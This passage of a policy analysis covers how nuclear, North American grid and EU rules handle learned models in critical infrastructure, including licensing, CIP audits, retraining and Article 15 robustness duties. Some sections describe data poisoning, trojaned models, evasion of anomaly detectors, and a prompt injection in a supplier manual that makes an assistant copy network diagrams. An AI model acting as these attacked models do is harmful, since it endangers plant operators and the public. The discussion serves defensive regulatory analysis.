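NRC judges an AI tool as part of the licensed activity it supports, rather than regulating AI as a technology in its own right. In 2023 the agency began to examine whether its rules were adequate for this, and the Southwest Research Institute, a non-profit contractor, carried out the assessment. The institute first reviewed more than 500 regulatory guides, which are often more detailed than the regulations, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. It then looked for conflicts in the regulations themselves. NRC says the assessment found its framework "generally sufficient" for AI, though some areas may need clarification.

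The details are less reassuring. Dennis (2025), in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, lists eight categories of potential gap, which affect 71 guides:

- manual actions that a guide takes for granted
- special computations
- tests before and during start-up that may leave out AI
- conditions for people in the plant when it runs autonomously
- periodic testing, monitoring and reporting
- software for critical applications
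- support for radiation safety
- staff training and the design of equipment for human use

Several of these gaps exist because the guides assume that a person will act. For example, a guide might require that an operator can close a valve but not cover a model that closes it first. The gap in start-up testing is more serious for security, because a plant could complete its whole test programme without anyone testing the model.

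The institute recommended new guidance on the quality of training data, tests for rare events, fail-safe design, and the documentation of computations and predictions. It also suggested a pilot programme with a technology that the industry is likely to adopt. Dennis, a data scientist at the NRC, reports that the agency's working group prefers guidance to new regulations. The group also sees little promise in professional standards, which do not readily cover the gaps. Guidance suits a technology that changes every few months because it is quicker to write and revise than a regulation.

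Until the guidance exists, however, both the applicant and the regulator will find it hard to tell whether an application is complete. This is a serious weakness in a system that requires proof in advance. An applicant could submit thousands of pages on a model's accuracy without mentioning who had access to the training data, and the reviewer would have no agreed list to check the application against. Dennis recommends early meetings and draft reports, which help in individual cases but leave each applicant to negotiate how much evidence is enough. Spirito and colleagues add that regulators need training in data science to judge such evidence.

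Other countries have not filled the gap. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) and the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) joined NRC in publishing *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (CNSC, ONR and NRC, 2024), which states that it represents neither requirements nor guidance. Its principles are for developers and plant operators as well as regulators. By November 2026 NRC was also working with French and German organisations on software that analyses text, such as reports of events at plants, but that project concerns the regulators' own use of AI, not models that control a reactor.

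### Approving a model that keeps changing

Licensing has a clear advantage over supervision that begins after installation, because a developer who finds a weakness during design can still correct it cheaply. The NRC's 2026 proposal would require applicants to consider safety and security together during design, on the similar grounds that adding protection to a finished plant costs more. The regulator also has more influence before it issues a license than after a company has spent billions on a reactor that a city relies on for power.

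A licence covers a particular design. A frozen model fits this well because the plant runs the same version that engineers tested. A system that retrains every night would go through about 1,095 versions between two inspections three years apart. Approval of the original would reveal little about the latest version, particularly if an intruder had poisoned the data in small steps. Freezing the model avoids this, but its accuracy can fall as plant conditions drift from those in its training data.

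The three regulators recognise the appeal of continual learning. World Nuclear News' *Guidelines drawn up for AI use in nuclear sector* quotes them as saying that AI "could also be dynamically retrained to benefit from new information and experience". Nuclear Engineering International's *UK regulators issue nuclear AI guidelines* outlines their approach, which is to manage a system according to its autonomy and the consequences of its failure, from design through to deployment. By that reasoning, an update to a model that sorts maintenance reports would need much less scrutiny than an update to one that adjusts the reactor's water supply. The principle helps to decide which updates deserve attention, but an operator would still need to know which tests an update must pass and who has to approve it.

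The NRC's design proposal goes a little further and would have plants consider safety and security together throughout their lives, including before any change to their configuration. A retrained model would presumably count as such a change if it performed a safety function. Engineers could review a model that is retrained once a year, but they could hardly keep up with nightly retraining.

Spirito and colleagues propose that regulators oversee how companies design, validate and install models, with checkpoints at which a company must show that it has protected the model and its data. Plants would keep the model's outputs for the life of the facility, so that investigators could look for when its behaviour changed. They would also undergo periodic audits focused on machine learning. Spirito and colleagues also recommend regularly replacing a model with a retrained version as a defence against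 trojans. This conflicts with a fixed licence, because someone has to examine each replacement as a new model.

The NRC could make frequent updates practical by approving the retraining procedure instead of each new version of a model. The licence could specify where the data come from, which reference tests a new version must pass, and how far its answers may differ from those of the original. The NRC would then rely on the tests to show that each version is acceptable, but a model with a hidden trigger could pass them as easily as it passed the first review.

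The plant would therefore still need a way to stay safe when the model is wrong, which is consistent with the institute's recommendation on fail-safe design. A corrupted update is much less likely to cause an accident if the model cannot change the limits of a separate safety instrumented system or block a shutdown. It could still cause needless shutdowns or wear out equipment.

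## North American electricity: mandatory security standards and the audits of 2026

A North American electricity company that runs a machine-learning model on equipment important to the high-voltage grid must protect that equipment under the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, and auditors check whether it does.

### Why the rules became mandatory

A company that neglects security suffers only part of the resulting harm. When a transmission line shuts down, its power immediately moves to other lines and may overload them, so one company's failure can black out the customers of companies that did nothing wrong. A blackout can stop water pumps and medical equipment, and replacing a damaged large transformer can take more than a year.

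For decades the industry relied on voluntary standards. On 14 August 2003, several power lines in Ohio sagged into overgrown trees and shut down. The local company's alarm software had failed, so its operators did not realise what was happening. The regional coordinator's state estimator also failed to produce usable results for much of the afternoon. The outages spread, cutting power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Nobody had attacked the grid, but the blackout showed what happens when operators lack accurate information about it. A joint US-Canadian task force found that companies had violated the voluntary standards and recommended making them mandatory.

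### From Congress to the regional auditors

Congress followed that advice in 2005 by adding section 215 to the Federal Power Act. The section lets the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) certify an organisation to write and enforce reliability standards. FERC chose the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit body. NERC drafts the standards, and FERC approves them or orders changes. NERC delegates much of the monitoring and enforcement to six regional entities, but FERC can also enforce the standards itself. Canadian provinces decide for themselves which NERC standards to adopt.

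The law originally allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, and inflation adjustments have raised the limit to more than $1.5 million. Most penalties are far smaller. One of the largest for security violations was $10 million in 2019, for 127 violations.

FERC approved the first eight mandatory cybersecurity standards in January 2008. Revising them takes years because each change needs a draft, an industry vote and FERC's approval. FERC's *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025) notes that NERC developed the first CIP standards before cloud services existed, and that the versions in force in 2025 still did not mention them. NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (2026) examines whether the standards give enough basic protection against emerging risks.

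### Impact ratings and the duties that follow

The standards protect the bulk electric system, which consists mainly of equipment operating at 100 kilovolts or more and excludes local distribution networks. A device comes under the standards in its own right if its failure or misuse would harm the system within 15 minutes. Having a backup does not exempt a device.

The 15-minute test leaves out some influential models. A model that triggers emergency measures after a fault would probably meet it, because a grid can collapse in seconds. A model that forecasts the next day's demand probably would not, even though a false forecast could lead staff to schedule too few power stations. If the test covers a computer, it also covers the software and data on it, including a model's parameters.

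Companies must group these devices into systems and rate each system as high, medium or low impact. High ratings go mainly to control centres that run large parts of the grid. A control centre for power stations is at least medium impact if the stations it controls can together produce 1,500 megawatts or more within one interconnection, a network of synchronised lines and generators. WECC, the regional entity for the western grid, stresses to companies that this threshold greatly affects their duties.

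The table lists the standards that matter most for learned models. The examples are illustrations, since NERC wrote these standards for computer systems in general.

| Standard | Main duty | Example for a learned model |
|---|---|---|
| CIP-002 | Identify systems and rate their impact | Rate the system that includes the model's server |
| CIP-004 | Train staff and control their access | Decide who may sign in to the server |
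| CIP-007 | Install patches, block malicious code and log security events | Keep a record of failed sign-ins |
| CIP-010 | Control changes and look for vulnerabilities | Record the version of the program that runs the model |
| CIP-012 | Protect real-time data sent between control centres | Protect readings that another control centre supplies |
| CIP-013 | Manage risks from suppliers | Require the vendor to disclose known vulnerabilities |
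| CIP-015 | Monitor traffic inside protected networks | Use a learned detector to find unusual traffic |

CIP-003 sets out a much shorter list of duties for low-impact systems. The change-control rules in CIP-010 do not apply to these systems, so a company that wrongly rates a system as low impact might never record changes to that system's software.

FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026) approves stronger protections for low-impact facilities because a coordinated attack on many of them can do as much damage as an attack on one large facility. A shared model creates a similar risk without a coordinated break-in. If fifty small plants use the same vendor's forecasting model, one poisoned update could reach all of them.

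### How an audit works

Regional entities carry out most audits. NERC's rules have long required an audit at least every three years for companies that operate transmission or balance supply and demand, while other companies face audits according to their risk. FERC has also led several audits a year since 2016, with NERC and regional staff taking part.

The auditors first agree on the scope with the company and request data. The company lists everything to which a requirement applies, such as every account that can reach a control centre's servers. Auditors call this list the population and choose a sample from it. ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter May 2026* (2026) announces revised templates for these lists, on which auditors base later requests for evidence. The auditors cannot sample an AI tool that the company has left off the list unless they find it another way.

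During virtual and on-site visits, FERC's auditors inspect equipment, interview managers and technical staff, and watch them demonstrate their procedures. They compare what they see with policies, logs, emails and other records.

Sampling finds widespread failures more reliably than isolated ones. Suppose a company has 400 devices and the auditors check 20 at random. If 40 devices have the wrong configuration, the auditors have about an 88% chance of finding at least one. If only 4 do, the chance is about 19%. Auditors are therefore unlikely to find an intruder's change to a single detector this way, even if it would be obvious to anyone who examined that device.

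After the audit, the company receives any findings of possible noncompliance. The audits are not public, but FERC publishes a yearly summary that omits company names and includes voluntary recommendations on matters the standards do not cover.

A company remains responsible for work it gives to contractors. In 2025 FERC described a contractor who failed to check whether all of a company's firewall rules were still needed, which left unnecessary connections open. Another company hired a contractor to scan for vulnerabilities but took no part in analysing the results or deciding what to fix first. The same problem could easily arise with learned models, because many utilities will depend on vendors to train and test them.

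### The 2026 findings

FERC staff published their lessons from the 2026 audits on 13 October. According to *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*, an account of the report by the security consultancy Ampyx Cyber, most of the protections that auditors examined met the requirements. The three lessons concern AI tools, shared control of generators and late registration of new plants.

The auditors found AI tools increasingly embedded in networks that the CIP standards cover. Companies generally controlled the tools but varied in how they handled their access to systems and information. FERC's examples were ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot, according to Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP*. The finding therefore mainly concerns assistants built on language models and says little about how many utilities use learned detectors or forecasting models.

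FERC's report calls these tools "super intelligence". According to the law firm Arnold & Porter, an executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to use this term for AI, without changing the legal definition. In these documents, the term covers even an office assistant that summarises emails, so it does not imply superhuman ability.

FERC staff connected the tools to three requirements in CIP-004-7. R4 covers how companies authorise and review access to protected systems, R5 covers how they withdraw that access, and R6 covers access to sensitive information about those systems, such as a network diagram that would help an intruder.

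These requirements mostly concern people, so they fit an assistant imperfectly. Suppose an assistant works through the account of an engineer who is allowed to open every network diagram, and a prompt injection in a supplier's manual makes it copy the diagrams into an outgoing message. The access records would show an authorised account opening files it was allowed to open. Strict access rules would limit how many diagrams the assistant could reach, but a review of those rules would not reveal whether an attacker could manipulate it.

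In two cases, a parent company or contractor controlled generation for several registered operators from one place. Each operator rated its own systems as low impact, and none counted the total. For example, three operators with 600 megawatts each are all below the 1,500-megawatt threshold for medium impact, but a control centre that runs all three controls 1,800 megawatts, so it should be rated medium impact and meet the stricter requirements for that rating.

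Ampyx Cyber points out that FERC did not blame AI for these errors. But a learned model that set the output of all three operators' plants would concentrate control in the same way, and false data could affect all 1,800 megawatts at once. In 2025, FERC's auditors had found a related mistake in which some companies left small generators out of their totals. One type of case involved more than 500 small resources with a combined capacity of over 1,700 megavolt-amperes, a unit close to megawatts. FERC (2026) has since approved a new definition of "control center" to help companies identify high-risk assets.

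The auditors also found new solar, wind or battery plants that had started commercial operation before their owners registered them or rated their systems. Ampyx Cyber attributes this to confusion about when commercial operation begins for a plant built in phases. One company operated above the size threshold for more than a year before registering. Until a company registers and rates its systems, nobody audits them under the CIP standards.

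State regulators can ask about systems that fall outside the federal rules. *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* (Walton, 2026) reports that New York regulators were examining the new risks AI creates for infrastructure. Ampyx Cyber's *New York Utility AI Inventory Order* explains that the state gave twelve electric, gas and water utilities until 16 November to list every use of AI and describe how they govern it. Such a list could reveal an unapproved chatbot or a forecasting model that the 15-minute test excludes. Its accuracy depends on what the utilities know about their own software, and it will go out of date as vendors add features.

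### A new model behind the same product name

Suppose a utility uses a program that reads substation alarms and suggests which equipment has failed. The vendor replaces the program's model but keeps the product name. The old model correctly identified 95 of 100 recorded faults, and the new one identifies 97. The vendor can truthfully call this an improvement, but all three faults the new model misses are failures of the same type of circuit breaker. The utility needs to know this before its operators rely on the new version.

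CIP-010-4 requires a company to record a baseline configuration for high- and medium-impact systems. The baseline lists the operating system, applications, custom software, open network ports and security patches. Before departing from the baseline, the company must authorise the change and consider which security controls it could affect. For some items, the company must also verify the software's source and check that nobody has altered it, if the supplier provides a way to do so.

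Whether the new model triggers these duties depends on how the vendor delivers it.

| Baseline item | Vendor replaces a model on its own servers | Vendor replaces only the file of model parameters at the utility | Vendor installs a new program version at the utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system or firmware | No change | No change | Usually no change |
| Commercial or open-source applications and their versions | No change | No change if the program's version number stays the same | Changes |
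| Custom software | No change | Changes if the utility lists the parameters here | Usually no change |
| Open network ports | No change | No change | Changes only if the new version needs other ports |
| Security patches | No change | No change | Changes if the new version includes a patch |

A new program version enters the change process because its version number is different, but a new parameter file may not enter it, even though the file can alter the model's output just as much. If the utility treats the file as software and records its hash, the baseline comparison would show when the file has been replaced. Engineers would still have to test what the new file does.

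The utility may not notice when the vendor replaces a model on the vendor's own servers. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* warns that such an update can change an AI tool's behaviour without altering anything in the baseline. The access records do not show the change either, because the same staff still use the same accounts.

This case is less likely for software that directly controls the grid. FERC concluded in 2025 that companies using cloud services for high- or medium-impact systems were unlikely to prove compliance, partly because cloud providers conceal the details needed for a baseline. It advised them to verify that these systems had no components in the cloud. But companies generally had suitable controls for storing sensitive information in the cloud, so a cloud-based assistant that reads network diagrams is more plausible than one that opens breakers.

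Ampyx Cyber suggests recording the model's provider, identifier and version date, along with the release notes, test results and any decision to return to the previous version. It also recommends reopening approval when a tool gains new permissions or data sources, or when a company removes a step that required a person to approve the tool's actions. These suggestions are sensible, but a utility can follow them only if the vendor discloses changes. The utility therefore needs a contract that requires notice before an update and, preferably, lets it keep the old model while it tests the new one.

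If a detector retrains itself every night and the utility counts the detector's parameters as part of the baseline, the utility has to authorise 365 changes a year. If it leaves the parameters out, the detector can gradually learn to treat an attack as normal without any change to the baseline. As at a nuclear plant, it would be more practical to approve the retraining procedure instead of each version, but an auditor would have to accept that this satisfies the standard.

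### Monitoring inside the network

CIP-015 requires companies to look for intruders already inside a protected network, while many earlier CIP requirements focus on keeping them out. FERC ordered NERC to develop such a standard in January 2023 and approved the second version, CIP-015-2, on 10 August 2026. Ampyx Cyber's *The FERC Order and the Real Compliance Timeline* sets out when the duties begin.

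| Date | Systems that companies must start monitoring |
|---|---|
| 1 October 2028 | High-impact systems, and medium-impact systems with outside connections at control centres |
| 1 October 2029 | Systems that control or monitor physical and electronic access for those control centres |
| 1 October 2030 | Medium-impact systems with outside connections elsewhere, such as at substations |
| 1 October 2031 | Access systems associated with the medium-impact systems outside control centres |

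The August approval did not change these dates, which follow from the first version's schedule. The process will have taken almost nine years from FERC's order to the last deadline.

The first version, CIP-015-1, requires companies to collect data on network traffic, use at least one method to detect anomalous activity and evaluate what they find. It does not require machine learning. A company could instead list every permitted connection and investigate any others, which often works well on a control network because the same devices exchange the same kinds of messages every day. But many commercial monitoring products learn what normal traffic looks like, and the standard will probably increase their use because companies need to buy something that detects anomalies.

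Monitoring could expose some of the intruders in the water plant experiments. If an attacker places a laptop between the PLCs and the SCADA system, it may appear as a new device or an unexpected connection. A monitor that examines only connections would probably miss an attacker who takes over an approved device and sends false readings in correctly formed messages.

Learned monitors also share the weaknesses of other anomaly detectors. If an intruder is already in the network when a company installs a monitor, the monitor may learn to treat the intruder's traffic as normal. CIP-015-1 requires companies to protect stored monitoring data from unauthorised changes, which makes the archive harder to poison but does not stop an intruder from generating misleading live traffic. Engineers can reduce the risk by checking the traffic that the monitor has learned to treat as normal against a list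 of the connections the equipment needs.

### What an audit establishes about a learned model

CIP audits can establish that a company authorised the people who use a server, that sampled machines run the recorded software and that staff followed the required procedures. These checks matter for learned models because most of the attacks on water and grid models require access to live or stored data. An unnecessary firewall opening, like the one FERC found in 2025, could give an intruder that access.

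Audits do not measure how well a model resists false data. An audit of access and configuration would give the same result whether or not a detector could withstand the concealment attacks on WADI, and it would not show whether the training data were genuine.

Some important data also come from outside the protected networks. A weather company that supplies a utility's forecasting model does not have to follow CIP standards just because the utility uses its data. CIP-012 protects real-time data sent between control centres, but not readings sent from a substation to a control centre. An attacker who falsifies those readings at the substation could distort state estimation before CIP-012 applies.

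NERC would find it difficult to write an enforceable rule that simply required models to resist evasion and poisoning. Companies could be fined for breaking the rule, so it would need a clear test for compliance. But the result of a test depends on what the attacker knows and can change, and researchers have not agreed on a passing score.

NERC could more easily require companies to test each new version of an important model on a protected reference set, like the one that guards against gradual poisoning. Each company would set limits on missed attacks and false alarms in advance, keep the test results and explain any decision to use a version that failed. Auditors could then sample these records as they do firewall rules. They would also need to examine the staged attacks in the reference set, because a company could pass by choosing attacks that its model already detects.

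## The European Union: the AI Act and the cybersecurity laws

The North American CIP standards bind the companies that run the grid. The European Union regulates both operators and the companies that make the models and other equipment they buy. The AI Act, passed in 2024, sets requirements for AI systems according to the risk they pose. NIS2, a directive from 2022, requires operators in important sectors to manage their cybersecurity risks. The Cyber Resilience Act, also from 2024, covers the security of hardware and software that can connect to a network or another device.

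In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act. It rewrote the definition that determines which infrastructure models are high-risk and postponed the rules for those models to December 2027.

### When a model counts as high-risk

Most of the AI Act's technical requirements apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, and point 2 covers safety components that help to run critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or water, gas, heating and electricity supplies. A system can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a lift.

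Under the amended definition, a component is a safety component if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure endangers them. Systems used solely for non-safety aspects of optimisation, efficiency, automation or convenience are not safety components, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. Parliament and the Council wanted to stop the old, vaguer definition from making too many systems high-risk.

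Recital 55 of the Act gives two examples of safety components: systems that monitor water pressure and systems that control fire alarms in cloud computing centres. Recitals explain the purpose of an EU law but create no duties of their own.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May before the amendment became law, treat a model as high-risk under point 2 only if a member state has designated its operator as critical under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive. The same model could therefore be high-risk at one water company but not at another that has no designation. A supplier may not know which customers are designated, so the Commission suggests that operators demand compliance in their purchasing contracts without revealing their status. Safety components in nuclear energy production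 fall outside point 2, because other EU law covers them.

The table shows how the draft guidelines and the AI Act Service Desk's *Critical Infrastructure*, a Commission web page, classify some typical systems.

| System | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Pressure sensor in a drinking water network | Yes |
| Prediction of sewage overflows that affect drinking water | Yes |
| Detector of anomalies in grid data that supports decisions about load distribution, stability or shutdown | Yes |
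| Detector of anomalies in grid data that a human operator then checks | No |
| Warning to a grid control centre of a likely outage | No |
| Forecast of electricity demand, with safety functions handled separately | No |
| Forecast of grid imbalances over 15 minutes | No |
| Prediction of maintenance needs on a gas pipeline with independent safety systems | No |

The two anomaly detectors are hard to tell apart, since a detector that supports decisions normally sends its results to a person. The draft guidelines also state that human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk, so it is odd that they exclude a detector partly because an operator checks its results.

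The imbalance forecast is a more serious problem. The Service Desk accepts that a malfunction could affect grid stability and disrupt the electricity supply, but excludes the forecast because it sees no direct link between the forecast and the harm. Under the amended Act, the test is whether a failure would endanger health and safety, which a long blackout can do. In the simulated restoration after a blackout, a small forecast error left most of one microgrid's load without power. The Commission may have a good practical reason to leave out most forecasts, but its examples do not show how direct a danger must be to count.

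Backup systems can also keep a model out of the high-risk category. Under the draft guidelines, providers should consider whether another system would prevent the harm, whereas under the CIP standards a backup does not exempt a device. The European approach benefits plants that install independent protection, but if a cyber attack could disable both the model and its backup, the reason for leaving the model out of the category no longer holds.

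Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a listed system that performs only narrow or preparatory tasks. In its *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the law firm McCann FitzGerald expects this exemption to matter little for infrastructure, since a system that directly protects a plant does more than such tasks.

### The cybersecurity exclusion and the water detectors

Recital 55 also says that components intended solely for cybersecurity should not qualify as safety components, and the draft guidelines repeat this. Researchers trained and tested the detectors in the water experiments mainly to catch cyber attacks. If a vendor sold such a detector for that purpose alone, the high-risk rules would not apply to it.

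The result could change if the vendor described the product differently. The first safety function in the draft guidelines is detecting situations that may lead directly to physical harm, and the Commission's example is a system that detects abnormal behaviour in the operation of infrastructure. An autoencoder that warns of an overflowing tank, whether the cause is a stuck valve or an intruder, seems to fit that description. The result therefore depends on the word "solely", and a vendor who wants to avoid the high-risk rules has a reason to market the detector only as a security tool.

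The exclusion can exempt the models most likely to face a deliberate attacker from the article that requires resistance to such attacks. The detectors in the water experiments monitored the physical process, and when an intruder deceived them, the operators lost a warning that a tank was overflowing. The exclusion is easier to justify for most security software, such as a filter for suspicious emails, because its failure cannot damage a plant and other EU laws already cover its security.

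### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Under the AI Act Service Desk's text of *Article 15*, providers must state in the instructions for use the system's accuracy and how they measured it. A single accuracy figure could mislead a water company, because a detector that never raises an alarm can still score well. The company also needs the rates of missed attacks and false alarms.

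Paragraph 4 covers errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, and suggests backups and fail-safe plans. It also requires developers of systems that keep learning to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. A detector that retrains only on data it did not flag has this kind of feedback loop, because its outputs determine its next training data. The attacker in the poisoning experiments exploited this loop.

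Paragraph 5 covers deliberate attacks. High-risk systems must withstand attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the protection must include measures against:

- data poisoning
- model poisoning, which corrupts pre-trained components
- adversarial examples, also called model evasion
- confidentiality attacks
- model flaws

The measures must cover prevention, detection, response, recovery and control of the damage.

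*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) distinguishes errors caused by an adversary from errors with other causes, such as a change in the data. In a plant, a pressure gauge that drifts with age and an intruder who imitates the drift may send a model the same numbers. The developer has to prepare for the drift under paragraph 4 and the intruder under paragraph 5, and a test for one will often be useful for the other.

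Article 15 sets no numerical threshold. The Act does not specify how many missed attacks are acceptable, or whether a vendor must plan for an intruder who knows the detector completely or one who knows little about it. The WADI detector missed far more attacks against the first kind of intruder. The Act instead directs the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. A fixed figure in the law would soon have become outdated, but without one the provider has to decide what is appropriate.

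### Who checks compliance

A conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a product meets its legal requirements. For some products, an outside organisation called a notified body has to take part. The recitals of the 2026 amendment confirm that, among the uses in Annex III, notified bodies currently assess only biometric systems. A company that makes a model for a water network, which falls under point 2, does the assessment itself, a procedure the Act calls internal control.

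The provider checks that its quality management system meets the Act, compares the AI system's technical documentation with the requirements, and confirms that its design process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. It must also register the system, but infrastructure systems go into national registers instead of the public part of the EU database.

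The EU does not require an independent examination of an infrastructure model before it goes into service, in contrast to the American audits of utilities. National market surveillance authorities can later demand the provider's documents, investigate, and order the provider to correct or withdraw a system. Fines for breaking the high-risk rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, though smaller companies face lower limits. An authority with thousands of products to supervise will probably look at a pumping model only after a complaint or an accident.

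Self-assessment is cheaper and is done by people who know the product. Few outside bodies today could judge a falsified set of pump and level readings. But the developer, which wants to sell the product, also chooses which attacks to test and what counts as a good result.

Unlike the nuclear and North American rules, the Act specifies how to treat retraining. A substantial modification normally requires a new conformity assessment, but if a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial. A detector that retrains every night could therefore operate under one assessment of its retraining procedure. This is practical, but nobody has to check each new version for gradual poisoning unless the documented procedure includes such a test.

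### The unfinished cybersecurity standard

Harmonised standards are meant to define "appropriate" more exactly. Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write them at the European Commission's request. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then checks each standard against the Act and can publish a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Once it has done so, authorities presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the requirements it covers.

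The first standard to get this far, EN 18286, covers the quality management systems of AI providers. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July, and Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation, dates its legal effect to 14 October 2026. A company can use the standard to show that it has a sound process for testing its models, but the standard does not specify how well a model has to perform in those tests.

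The standard for Article 15's cybersecurity requirements is prEN 18282. The May draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), has separate parts on generative models and on each type of attack listed in Article 15(5). It also sets out tests for poisoning and adversarial attacks, including what the tester should assume the attacker knows, and has a section on acceptance criteria. The public could comment until 15 July, according to a notice from the German standards body DIN, *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

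The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a small perturbation compared to a typical one. This definition suits images better than industrial plants, where an intruder may change a few readings by a large amount or replay genuine ones. Because the draft also requires providers to identify the attacks relevant to their system, a careful developer would test for large changes and replayed readings, but others could cite the definition to justify testing only small changes.

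Providers may use alternative measures where a technique is not reasonably attainable, if they justify the choice in their documentation. Some flexibility is unavoidable. Adversarial training, for example, does not readily apply to detectors that learn only from normal data. But if no outside body reads the justification, a weak one may go unnoticed for years.

To speed up AI standards, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to let some of them skip the final vote if the public enquiry goes well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) adds that comments from the enquiry would then have to wait for the next version. If the cybersecurity standard skipped the vote, an engineer's objection to its image-based definition might not change the first edition.

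### The delay to 2027 and 2028

The high-risk rules for Annex III systems, including those used in infrastructure, were due to apply from 2 August 2026 but will now apply from 2 December 2027. For safety components in regulated products, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

Parliament and the Council gave two main reasons: the standards were late, and so were many national authorities and assessment arrangements, which would have made compliance unnecessarily expensive. The state of prEN 18282 supports the first reason, because in August 2026 a developer would have had to prove an appropriate level of resistance to adversarial examples without any recognised test for it.

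The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would have made the length of the delay depend on when standards and other support became available, with the 2027 and 2028 dates as the latest possible. The final law fixes the dates instead. Companies can plan for them, but the rules may still take effect before the standards are ready, or some time after.

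Digital rights groups such as EDRi opposed the wider package of changes as a weakening of EU protections. For infrastructure, the best argument against the delay is that high-risk systems put on the market before the new date are exempt from the Act unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The amendment makes clear that this exemption covers every unit of the same type and model, not just those already sold. If a vendor lawfully sells one pumping controller in November 2027, it can keep selling identical ones for years without meeting Article 15.

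Control equipment often stays in service for decades, so exempt models sold over sixteen months could remain in use into the 2040s. The exemption also discourages vendors from redesigning old models to resist false data, because a redesign may bring a model under the full rules. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. That deadline may apply to many city water departments, but its application to separate companies owned by cities is less clear.

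On balance, the delay was easier to justify than the breadth of this exemption. Parliament and the Council could have let vendors wait for the standards and still set a final date for all infrastructure systems, as they did for those that public authorities use.

### What NIS2 requires of operators

NIS2 already applies to many operators, whether or not their models are high-risk. It covers most medium-sized and large organisations in 18 sectors, including energy, drinking water and waste water. NIS2 is a directive, so it takes effect through national laws, which member states had to apply from 18 October 2024. In May 2025 the Commission sent formal warnings to 19 member states that were late.

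Operators must take proportionate measures to manage risks to their networks and information systems. These include access control, backups, staff training, supplier security, and procedures to test whether the measures work. Senior managers have to approve the measures and can be liable for failures. NIS2 has no rules specific to adversarial machine learning, but its general duties cover the computer that runs a detector and the historian that stores the detector's training data. An intruder would need to reach these systems in most of the attacks on water plants.

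After a significant incident, an operator must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and normally a final report a month after that. An incident is significant if it causes, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss, or considerable damage to others. These deadlines start when the operator becomes aware of the incident, so an attack that keeps a detector from raising an alarm can also delay the reporting.

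NIS2 divides operators into "essential" and "important" entities. Authorities can inspect essential entities at any time, order security audits and scan their systems for weaknesses. They normally investigate important entities only when there is evidence of a problem. The maximum fine must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for essential entities, and €7 million or 1.4% for important ones, whichever is higher. An operator that a state has designated as critical always counts as essential. NIS2 inspections are therefore Europe's nearest equivalent to a CIP audit, though their depth and frequency vary between countries.

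In November 2025 the Commission proposed a single entry point for companies to report incidents under several EU laws, which would save staff time during an attack. In January 2026 it proposed amendments to NIS2, including lighter supervision of some mid-sized companies. That could mean fewer inspections at some regional utilities. Neither proposal changes an operator's duties until Parliament and the Council adopt it, and member states would also have to write the NIS2 amendments into national law.

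### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires of manufacturers

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to manufacturers of "products with digital elements", which include networked PLCs, SCADA programs and pressure sensors with radio links. Manufacturers must assess cybersecurity risks, sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, protect data from tampering and provide security updates, usually for at least five years. Most of these duties begin on 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's high-risk rules for infrastructure take effect.

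One duty started earlier, on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer must now send a first warning within 24 hours of learning about an actively exploited vulnerability in its product or a severe incident that affects the product's security. The duty covers products already on the market as well as new ones. It could help a water company whose supplier discovers that intruders are exploiting the same model of controller elsewhere.

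The Cyber Resilience Act also fills part of the gap that the AI Act leaves for security tools. Its list of important products includes intrusion detection systems, which generally need an assessment by an outside body or a European cybersecurity certificate. A machine-learning detector of suspicious network traffic could fall outside the AI Act's high-risk rules but face a stricter check under the Cyber Resilience Act. A detector of abnormal tank levels is less certain to fit the category.

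A high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements is also treated as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, as far as the manufacturer's declaration covers them, so companies don't have to prove the same thing twice. But the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements are for digital products in general and do not list poisoning or evasion. Under one of its recitals, the risk assessment for a high-risk AI system should consider both. Without that assessment, a manufacturer could encrypt every message and sign every update but still sell a model that can be misled by false readings.

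### Example: a model that sets pumping pressure

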